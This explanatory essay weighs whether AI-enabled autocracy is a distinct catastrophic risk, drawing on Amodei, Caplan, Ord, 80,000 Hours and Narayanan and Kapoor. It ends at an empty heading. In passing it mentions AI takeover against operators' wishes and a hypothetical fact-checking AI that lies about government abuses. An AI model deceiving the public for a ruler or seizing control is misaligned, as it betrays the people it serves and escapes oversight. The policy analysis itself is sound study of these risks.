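# AI-enabled autocracy: surveillance, targeting and manipulation as tools for concentrating power, and whether this is a distinct catastrophic risk

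## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI-enabled autocracy is rule by one person or a small group that faces no effective checks and depends on artificial intelligence (AI) to watch, sort, coerce or persuade the people it governs. Several researchers, and the head of at least one large AI company, think such a regime could be harsher and last longer than the dictatorships of the twentieth century, because it would need far fewer human helpers. Some of them rank it with engineered pandemics and machines that escape human control. Critics answer that dictatorship is an old problem, or that a world where powerful AI is available to everyone could be even more dangerous.

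### From watching to acting

The Moscow metro is a small-scale example of the parts of this claim. Riders can pay with their faces through a camera system called Sfera, which the city presented as a modernisation to speed up payment. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems in six countries, collects reports that police also use Sfera. The system draws on records from outside law enforcement, including passport databases, so it can be used to match a face to a name. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents over their part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier anti-government protests also reported being arrested shortly before large holidays, when no new protest had taken place.

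Cameras collect faces, software labels some of them as matches, someone decides which of the matched people to stop, and officers make the arrest. Meanwhile, the public hears that the system makes ticket gates quicker. In Moscow, people still did much of this work. The worry about AI-enabled autocracy is that AI could carry out most of these steps across a whole country.

Mass surveillance, the first link, means collecting and reading information about most of a population, not only about suspects. Flock Safety, an American company, has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and they record passing drivers who have done nothing wrong. Reading the information is harder than collecting it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a government that records every conversation on every street corner. In his example,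 AI could transcribe the recordings and work out who is loyal, though there would once have been too much talk for anyone to sort through.

Classification means sorting people into groups, such as loyal or suspect, by a score or label computed from data. Banks do it when they score borrowers. Amsterdam tried a system called SlimmeCheck to detect fraud in welfare applications. In testing, its developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. The city dropped the system after a series of bias audits.

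Targeting means choosing which people the state will act against, whether by arrest, deportation, attack or loss of services. For example, a tax office with ten thousand odd-looking returns but only enough staff for two hundred audits has to choose whom to audit. In Gaza, the Israeli military's Lavender system recommended people to target for killing, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The military says analysts checked each recommendation against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite describe analysts who spent 20 seconds on a name, confirming only that the target was male.

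A state does not need advanced AI at every step. The police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained Uyghurs on a large scale, takes in medical, biometric, location and phone data and uses sophisticated image recognition. But simple hand-written rules, without machine learning, determine who is detained.

Manipulation means changing beliefs or behaviour by deception or by exploiting weaknesses, whereas persuasion works through reasons and true information. A shop persuades customers when it lists its rivals' prices, but manipulates them when it advertises a "last ten minutes" discount that never ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of state manipulation, in which an official fact-checking AI corrects most common errors honestly but gives false answers about the government's human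 rights abuses. The Moscow story is a borderline case, because quicker gates may be a real benefit and silence about the arrests was deceptive only if officials already had them in mind.

### Why rulers have needed other people

To clear protesters from a square, a ruler needs soldiers or police who will follow orders, clerks who keep the lists of names, and workers whose taxes pay for both. But any of them can refuse to cooperate: soldiers may hold their fire, clerks may lose a file or warn a friend, and workers can strike. The ruler also needs the support of the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who make up what Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe as the ruling coalition. A ruler who loses their support may face a leadership challenge or a coup.

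Dependence on other people has restrained rulers. People may refuse an order, and the ruler has a selfish reason to keep them fairly healthy and content. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that such people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. Large projects have also needed large staffs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a leader with a project of that size has had to persuade many people that it is at least tolerable.

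These restraints have often failed. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), estimates that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the last century. (A totalitarian government tries to control nearly every part of life to remake how people behave, while a merely authoritarian one aims only to stay in power.) Many soldiers and clerks cooperated in those deaths. The argument about AI therefore depends only on the premises that some human helpers sometimes refuse, that rulers know this and hold back a little because of it, and that machines would remove the risk of refusal. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an ever smaller group could watch and control a population without enlisting millions of citizens as willing functionaries.

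### Tightening a hold and seizing one

Writers on AI-enabled autocracy often conflate two different events. A government that already rules may use AI to watch people more closely and punish them more reliably, or a small group may use AI to take power it did not have. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

Established governments already have an army, a police force, a tax office and a population used to obeying, and AI makes these institutions cheaper to run and more thorough. Conspirators start with none of these, so AI has to supply the force itself. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described three routes to seizing power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group…*. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build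 its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office. The third route is harder to classify, because elected leaders already hold power lawfully and seize only the part that the law withholds. It still makes sense to call this a seizure, because the courts and legislature lose powers that were theirs.

Evidence that AI helps incumbents strengthen their hold on power is poor evidence that it could help a small group seize power. All six systems that Sania and colleagues studied served governments, armies and police forces that were already in place, and none put anyone into an office they did not already hold. They show what an incumbent can do with cameras and databases, but systems like the one in the Moscow metro have little bearing on whether twenty people with a large computing centre could overthrow a state.

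The two events may also bring different people to power. A selection effect is the tendency of people who are already worse to seek and win power, as opposed to power making them worse once they have it. 80,000 Hours expects this effect to be strong where somebody grabs power, because people willing to do so probably have other bad traits. An official who inherits a surveillance system has not been selected in this way, though having the system may still corrupt them.

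Power concentration is a wider term than autocracy. It means a shift of control over important decisions to fewer people, and it becomes extreme when a handful decide nearly everything that matters. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme case: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dictator who used AI to rule one middle-sized country would head an AI-enabled autocracy but fall well short of extreme power concentration. Similarly, 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. A group that captured one in a coup may therefore still be far from controlling the future.

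### Catastrophic and existential

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large and widespread harm, but authors and laws set different thresholds. A description of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that accompanies Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, defines such a risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Another description of the same book, which accompanies Robin Hanson's chapter, *Catastrophe, social collapse, and human extinction* (2008), refers instead to "death and destruction on a global scale". A worldwide regime that frightened everyone but killed few people would clearly meet the well-being standard but might not meet the death and destruction standard.

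An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, through extinction or an irreversible bad state. The idea goes back to *Existential Risks*, a paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2001, which grouped threats of extinction with threats that would destroy the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation stands but is stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described a world in chains under a global totalitarian regime.

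An EA Forum entry on dystopias explains that Ord also sorts them by whether none, some, or most (perhaps all) of the people in them want them. A regime that relies on cameras and arrests is the middle kind, which Ord calls enforced, because the rulers want it and their subjects do not. If manipulation worked well enough, the subjects would come to want it too. Nobody would then feel oppressed, and it would be much harder to say what had gone wrong.

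Permanence separates a terrible regime from an existential catastrophe. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or its values, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. A dictatorship that ruins forty years and then falls is a disaster for everyone who lived through it, but the long-term future remains open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this test strictly in defining permanent human disempowerment, which could occur even while people are alive and prosperous. Humanity must have lost both its meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not meet that standard while people can still take those decisions back. Read literally, the definition may not cover dictatorship, since a dictator is human and keeps plenty of influence. Ord's unrecoverable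 dystopia covers it more clearly.

There is also a dispute about how to measure the loss. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether to count lost potential or lost expected value, which is the total worth of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a world regime takes hold and its subjects have a one in a hundred chance of ever overthrowing it. One could say that humanity's potential survives, because a good future is still possible, but nearly all the expected value is already lost. People who agree on every fact about such a regime could therefore still disagree about whether the catastrophe had happened.

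### Three senses of "distinct"

Calling AI-enabled autocracy a distinct risk may mean that it has a distinct cause. The AI disaster researchers discuss most is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of all humans, including their operators. Autocracy can come about even when AI is intent-aligned, meaning that it does what its operators want, whether or not what they want is good. 80,000 Hours notes that people who seek power may hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them. Better alignment would remove that reason to hesitate, so it might make autocracy more likely.

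"Distinct" may also refer to the kind of harm. Pandemics and wars are catastrophes because they kill. An autocracy could cause a lasting loss of freedom without mass death, and its people might even live in great material comfort if the rulers chose to share the wealth. How severe this harm is depends on whether one counts only lives lost or also values self-government for its own sake.

"Distinct" may also mean that the risk needs its own remedy, because the measures that prevent other AI disasters would not prevent this one and some could make it more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments afraid of AI-assisted bioterrorism might restrict powerful AI to a trusted few and watch everybody else closely, which could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. They call abuse by rulers "top-down" misuse and abuse by citizens "bottom-up". But some remedies overlap. 80,000 Hours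 gives the example of audits that look for hidden goals in an AI system, which should make tampering harder whether a human or another AI is behind it.

A risk can be distinct in one of these senses but not in another. If obedient AI helped a dictator kill millions, the cause would differ from that of an AI takeover, but the harm would be of a familiar kind. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using "distinct" in different senses.

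### The idea since 2008

Fear of machine-aided tyranny is much older than modern AI. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) has a television that watches its viewers. But the topic is fairly new to the study of catastrophic risk. Caplan previewed his argument on the economics site Econlib in 2005, and his 2008 chapter discusses brain scans and genetic screening more than AI. Ord's book followed in 2020. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues included concentration of power in their survey of catastrophic AI risks. Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups in 2025, and Amodei's essay appeared in January 2026.

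This work has produced three positions. The first is that AI-enabled autocracy would be a catastrophe in its own right, even if the AI did exactly what its operators asked and no single event killed anyone. The second is that it is an old political problem with new tools and belongs with the long-standing study of how dictators rise, rule and fall. The third is that concentrated control may be bad but is less dangerous than the alternatives, which include a reckless race between AI developers, a war between great powers, and biological weapons available to anyone who wants them.

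## The case that AI-enabled autocracy is a catastrophe in its own right

People who hold this view think a lasting dictatorship run with AI belongs on the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, even if it never killed many people at once. No single author makes the whole argument, but the parts fit together as follows:

1. AI frees a ruler from depending on other people's cooperation.
2. AI lets the ruler find dissent early and stop it before it spreads.
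3. Rulers whom nobody can check do great harm.
4. A regime with these advantages would be very hard to end.
5. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is therefore comparable to that of other catastrophes.

The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that somebody has a reasonable chance of setting up such a regime.

### Force without soldiers, and lists of the disloyal

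Both Amodei and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, base the first premise on how human helpers have restrained rulers. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds the example of an automated drone army obeying an unlawful order to which trained soldiers might have objected.

If this premise is wrong, and a ruler still needs thousands of officers and technicians, those people can still refuse. The regime would be a familiar kind of dictatorship with better equipment. It might still be murderous, since the dictators of the last century killed millions of people with human helpers, but there would be less reason to expect AI to produce something worse.

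Amodei's fears depend on what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He describes four tools it could give a ruler. The first is a force of millions or billions of armed drones, which could defeat any army and follow every citizen. The second is surveillance by an AI that could break into almost any computer, read the world's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so. The third is propaganda, which he expects to become far more powerful. Some people already have chatbot girlfriends or develop delusions while talking to a chatbot, and he thinks models that had spent years learning about people could brainwash many of them, perhaps most. The fourth is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", which could plan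 diplomacy and war and work out how to get the most from the other three tools.

The drones support the claim about cooperation, and the surveillance supports the claim about dissent. Propaganda would make both tools less necessary, because a ruler has little need to watch or threaten people who sincerely support him. Propaganda is also the most speculative of the four. Strategic advice would help any ambitious government, democratic or not.

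If the drones work but the surveillance doesn't, opponents can still find each other and organise, and the ruler would have to crush them in the open. Obedient weapons might be enough for that, so the argument could still hold, but the regime would be bloodier and its actions much easier for other countries to see.

### Who might use these tools

Amodei ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, the political power they already have and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have laws against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but a tool that needs only a few operators could let officials get around those laws. Undemocratic countries that host large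 data centres come third, because their governments might seize the centres.

Amodei puts AI companies, including his own, fourth on the list. They have the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He leaves terrorists off this list, although he worries about them elsewhere in the essay. His reason is that seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, while destroying things may take very little power.

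Amodei accepts that nuclear weapons may protect other countries from a state armed with such tools, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on them. He argues that powerful AI might find a way to track and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. And an attacker might go ahead despite the threat, since it is unclear whether any government would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones.

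Another objection is that defences will improve along with attacks, since drones can fight drones and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei thinks this would work only for defenders whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. Defenders may fall behind, because each generation of AI can help build the next, and a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Even if several countries were evenly matched and safe from one another, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

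Amodei has a stake in this. Anthropic supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and it campaigns for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Its *2028* paper moves directly from the danger of automated repression to arguing for those limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, agrees with Amodei about chips. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he calls it "curious" that AI companies come only fourth on the list, and he thinks Amodei is severely limited in what he can say publicly about them. He also doubts that such an adversarial view of China will lead to a good outcome.

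Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* is much harsher. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive. It also argues that Amodei encourages the arms race he says he fears by treating China as an enemy, and that his company would profit from it.

That is mainly a criticism of Amodei's foreign policy. He agrees that the Chinese people would suffer most from the repression he describes. If more than a billion people lost all hope of a say in their own government, the harm would be enormous even if China never threatened anyone else. Amodei's interests are a better reason to distrust the order of his list than to dismiss the tools on it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) that governments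 could tighten their hold with cameras, monitoring of online discussion, AI-driven policing and military weapons. He also writes that if one democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy then failed, all of humanity could be in danger.

### Why the old regimes ended

One objection to the claim that such a regime would be hard to end is that the worst regimes of the last century didn't last. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived and concludes that these regimes could have lasted much longer.

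Caplan's clearest case is Nazi Germany. Hitler had no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan thinks that if Hitler had listened to them, he would probably have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

Caplan argues that communist systems changed because new leaders took over. The systems' failures don't explain the timing, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people to death, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks the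 party could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners.

He argues that new leaders so often softened mainly because free countries existed next door. Senior officials, who included the future leaders, were the people most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can avoid this exposure by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas, and it falls behind until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk.

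A single totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because with no outside world it could stagnate indefinitely. Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because officials who looked abroad would see only the same misery. This resembles Amodei's fear of several powers that each repress their own people, except that in Caplan's account a single free and prosperous country could destabilize all the others.

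Caplan thinks surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably wouldn't make it last longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole nation in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He argues that the main threat came from secret sceptics inside the party rather than ordinary dissidents. These sceptics ended totalitarianism, and cameras in the street would not have exposed them. He worries more about brain scans that could screen officials for doubt, genetic tests that could identify independent-minded people, and drugs that would keep a leader alive for centuries.

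This weakens the usual argument about early detection, but AI might now fill the role that Caplan gave to brain scanners. If an AI could infer a person's real opinions from years of messages, a dictator would gain most by using it on his own ministers. 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator could avoid succession altogether. He could put an AI in charge of the army and the police, instruct it to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and use error-correcting techniques to stop those goals from drifting.

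Caplan's chapter conflicts with Amodei's fear of a runaway lead, which assumes that someone could exploit a breakthrough before it spread. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper, *What is a Singleton?*, that a country might subjugate the rest of the world after a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before anyone could use it to rearrange world politics.

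If the regime would fall within a few decades, most of the case for calling it an existential catastrophe disappears. Caplan says that inherently short-lived totalitarianism probably wouldn't count as a global catastrophic risk either, but that seems too strong. By his own figures, Mao's Great Leap Forward starved 30 million people, and a disaster of that size would meet most definitions of a global catastrophe even if the government changed soon afterwards.

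### What an unchecked ruler would do

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Rose Hadshar uses this example in her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration to show what a small group can do when nobody can stop it. In a democracy, a large part of the population has to support the government's general direction, which usually keeps violent extremists from using the state against their own people. Without this check, much depends on who the rulers are, so Hadshar worries about what kind of people gain such power and about power corrupting those who start out with good intentions.

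Unchecked rulers do harm through bad mistakes as well as cruelty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan attributes such failures partly to fear, since an official who warns of a coming disaster sounds like a critic, and critics are in danger. Bengio compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that settles on the single most likely interpretation of its data, whereas a democracy weighs many interpretations and combines them. He adds that a regime whose first concern is its own power will take more risks with AI. But Caplan thinks that totalitarian governments can deal well with the dangers they take seriously. Stalin, for example, built nuclear weapons very quickly by giving them priority over the rest of the economy.

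The argument has an internal tension, because autocrats repress people largely out of fear of losing power. If AI made a ruler completely secure, he would have no practical reason left to jail a journalist or torture a dissident. The more durable the regime, the less it may need to hurt anyone. Hadshar takes this objection seriously but doesn't find it very convincing, because spite and fanaticism would remain.

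Caplan gives a stronger reply from history. He argues that totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. A perfectly secure ruler with the same ambition would still want to remake people, and would have unlimited time to do it. The reply is weaker for a ruler who only wants to stay in office and live well, and it may not apply if drugs or genetic engineering made people so docile that the ruler had no need to punish them.

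### What people lose under a kind ruler

The argument also applies to kind rulers. Suppose AI has made everyone rich, nobody goes to prison for a joke, and the ruler sincerely wants people to do well. Hadshar thinks the future could still be much less good than it might have been.

Even under a kind ruler, almost everyone would have lost their political voice. They might approve of every decision the ruler made, but they would have no part in making it and no way to object if he changed his mind. An enslaved person whose owner is generous and rarely gives orders may live comfortably, but most people would still say that something is badly wrong. If justice and self-government are valuable in themselves, then the population has lost something valuable even if the ruler stays kind forever.

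Welfarists can deny that losing political power is bad in itself, because they hold that only how well people's lives go matters in the end. On their view, a vote is useful because it protects people from bad rulers. Hadshar accepts in a note that, on such a view, nobody would need political power under a benevolent dictator who could permanently guarantee high welfare. That conclusion depends largely on what counts as welfare. Such a dictator could supply pleasure, comfort and most of the things people want, but if taking part in decisions about one's own society is itself part of a good life, he could not supply that while making all the decisions himself. Welfarists may also doubt that anyone could give a permanent guarantee, which would be a practical reason to keep elections.

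The world would probably also become less varied. When many people have power, they support many different ways of life, including some that their neighbours find pointless. A kind ruler who loved farming villages might pay for thousands of them and let cities decline, without forbidding anything. On many views, a world with fewer ways of life is worse, even if each person is just as happy. People who think only happiness matters would disagree, as would those who think the ruler has found the one best way of life.

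Hadshar's last worry is that there would be less moral reflection. Welfarists will find this worry harder to dismiss, because it doesn't assume that reflection is valuable in itself. People find moral mistakes by arguing and by trying different ways of living, and a ruler whom nobody can contradict may never discover his. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A kind Roman emperor might have fed every slave in the empire well and never thought of freeing them. A ruler would have to be right about morality to avoid this problem, which is much harder than being kind. Only someone who thinks that there are no moral mistakes, or that we have already found them all, can dismiss the worry completely.

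Hadshar is least sure about this third harm. A ruler who cared about ethics might encourage more reflection than a busy, competitive world would, although that reflection would draw on a narrower range of experience. She also finds all these specific arguments less robust than the common-sense judgement that it is wrong to hand the future to a few people. So if unchecked rulers did no ordinary harm, only people who hold certain moral views, or who think a permanent error is likely, would still have reason to call the outcome a catastrophe.

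### How large the expected harm is

A regime that kills nobody can still be an existential catastrophe if it is what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* applies this idea to a global totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time, and adds that a perpetual one might be as bad as extinction or worse. Caplan made the same suggestion in 2008. Such a regime could be worse because each new generation would suffer under permanent terror, whereas extinction leaves nobody to suffer.

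The probabilities are much less certain. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that countries merge. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state.

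80,000 Hours roughly estimates that the risk of stable totalitarianism over about the next century is below 1 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent over ten centuries is about half a per cent per century if spread evenly, so the two figures are close. This isn't very reassuring, because both are guesses and Caplan gave little thought to AI when he made his.

The expected harm then depends heavily on how long the regime lasts. A half per cent chance of a regime that kills 100 million people, roughly the toll of the last century's totalitarian governments, has an expected toll of 500,000 lives. For a half per cent chance of human extinction, the figure is 40 million, counting only the eight billion people alive today. If the regime lasted a thousand years and killed 100 million people every century, its expected toll would rise to 5 million, ten times that of an equally likely pandemic that killed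 100 million people once, but still well below that of extinction. The regime could match extinction only if, apart from the deaths, it is very bad for billions of people to live for centuries in fear and without a say in how they are governed.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world. It ranks stable totalitarianism lower, as an "emerging challenge", because reaching it would take several unlikely steps. Extreme power concentration covers many more cases, since the few people in control might run a company and need not terrorise anyone.

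In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that a totalitarian world order is probably more likely than most people think, but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also explained why a risk can be too small for any one person to worry about and still deserve serious work. If a life is worth $10 million, then a one-in-a-million risk to each of seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion.

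## The case that it is an old political problem with new tools

People who hold this view consider AI-enabled autocracy harmful, but they think rulers have always used new technology against their subjects, and that courts, elections and oversight of the police determine how far a ruler can go in doing so. They would study the problem as political scientists and civil liberties lawyers already do, and they doubt that calling it a new kind of catastrophe helps.

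*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known version of this case. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and list mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarian governments among its large-scale risks, one level below the catastrophic ones. But they add that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

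### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many steps separate a new AI ability from its effect on society. Somebody has to build a product around it, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change. Each of these steps is slow and gives people a chance to shape the outcome. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users turned to them on any given day.

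The same argument applies to an interior ministry that buys a highly capable model. It still has databases that don't match, officers who distrust the software and rival departments that won't share files. The Xinjiang police platform, with its advanced cameras and human-written detention rules, suggests that even a rich and determined state may use sophisticated software for only part of the job.

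AI has improved very quickly in 2026, but that alone doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected slow effects even if abilities grew fast. In the same newsletter in May 2026, they and three colleagues accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on some tasks. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted another reply from them that month, disagreed with them about danger. He agreed with them about jobs, as American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent.

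Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction bears on Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" and the second on the propaganda he fears. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario about superintelligence, replied that evolution put no particular pressure on people to forecast as well as possible, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology. They also think forecasting is unlike chess, where sheer computing power gives AI a decisive advantage.

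The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will be slow, the first of six claims it rejects. Another objection, which applies particularly to power, is that many of the brakes on adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe are protections that a free society provides, such as malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation in medicine. A dictator's security service faces none of these. It also doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI, so figures on growth and employment are weak evidence of what a few well-funded agencies could do.

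Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Thompson. They write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They have cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but people plotting a coup are in a similar position. They need a tool to work only once and don't have to reform a bureaucracy. So the argument from slow adoption is fairly strong against the fear that existing governments will suddenly become all-powerful, but much weaker against the fear of a coup. Researchers could settle much of this dispute by measuring how quickly armies and police forces put new models to use. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

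### Politics before technology

Nazi Germany used IBM's machines to organise genocide, but the machines did not cause Nazism. People who see AI-enabled autocracy as an old problem think of AI in the same way. They argue that autocracy comes from weak courts, parties that a leader has captured, and fear, and that AI makes an autocracy more efficient without changing what it is. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *We Need Not Focus So Much on AI Technology* (2026), a contributor concludes that the political, cultural and regulatory systems around AI deserve more attention than the technology. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* gives a more alarming account, but it too describes AI as worsening a democratic decline that is already under way.

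Sania and colleagues based their study of six AI systems on scholarship that mostly predates modern AI, including Juan Linz's 1964 work on Franco's Spain and Hannah Arendt's on Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia. They drew six features of authoritarian rule from this scholarship, such as pre-emptive arrests and safeguards that exist only for show. They write that none of these practices originated with AI, but that AI can extend their reach, cut their cost and hide who is responsible.

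American history offers some support for this view. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, terrorists' use of dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance, and the country accepted this. When encryption software spread, the federal government restricted its export, proposed a way to access everyone's private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of that, and encryption now protects online banking. The two technologies differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that politics explains the different outcomes, but it does show that a new tool need not lead to one fixed result.

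Amsterdam's welfare system, SlimmeCheck, is a more recent case. When the city dropped it, officials cited test results showing that it performed worse than the process it was meant to replace. Independent evaluators had worked with the city, the results were public, and stopping the system did not require removing anyone from power.

Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, and found that they didn't. British police, for example, run face-recognition vans under a patchwork of recommendations, with no dedicated law, and officers have wide discretion over when to use them. This finding doesn't establish that politics matters less than the argument claims, because the study looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work. For the same reason, it can't show whether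 a camera in London is as dangerous to the people it watches as one in Xinjiang.

The best reply is that efficiency can change the nature of a regime if inefficiency protected people. A secret police force that needs ten officers to follow one suspect has to leave most people alone. If software could follow everyone, that restraint would disappear, even if the law, the ruler and his motives stayed the same. Both sides can agree that politics decides who first gets these tools, but they disagree on the factual question of whether ordinary politics would still work afterwards. The answer depends mainly on whether rulers would still need other people to carry out their orders, and partly on whether AI can solve the autocrat's old problem of finding out what frightened subjects really think.

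### AI for the ruled

A ruler's opponents can use AI too. A newspaper can use it to search a million leaked files, and a provincial governor who distrusts the president can get advice from a model much like the president's. Kapoor and Narayanan think the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that remains true, no ruler will have a monopoly on advanced AI for long.

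They also describe a case in which attackers and defenders had the same tools and the defenders gained more. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been free for years. Criminals could use them, but the people who maintain a system can inspect it more deeply than outsiders can, and the programs became a standard part of defence. In *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend, Reid and colleagues (2025) want to extend this idea to politics with technical standards for privacy and for explaining what AI systems do, and with "adversarial tools" that citizens could use directly against such systems. A simple example is an altered photograph that face-recognition software can't match.

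Some writers fear that AI will weaken the state too much. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the spread of powerful AI to ordinary computers is eroding the state's monopoly on violence. If he is right, the state may be losing control rather than gaining it.

One weakness of this argument is that a police state needs cameras, passport records, officers and cells as well as a model. Having the same software as the police doesn't give protesters the power to arrest people. AI might therefore help both sides about equally with hacking, research and planning, but help the state much more with surveillance and force. The state can also try to take these tools away from its opponents. Leicht reports that American officials are already considering restrictions on open models, and an autocrat could ban them more easily.

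Giving citizens the technology can even add to the state's power. The businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who buy Flock Safety's number-plate cameras own the footage, so in principle no government controls the system. But Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing between these owners and the police gave federal agencies a way around state laws on the data. Because responsibility was spread so widely, nobody was clearly in charge of preventing abuse, and the system was harder to dismantle.

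A weaker state also doesn't always make people freer. Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarian rule. It suggests that technology is squeezing this corridor from both sides, with cryptography and social media weakening public authority while machine learning makes central surveillance easier. Gains by one group of citizens may therefore not offset gains by the police. Which side gains more is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from tool to tool.

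### Harm that is already happening
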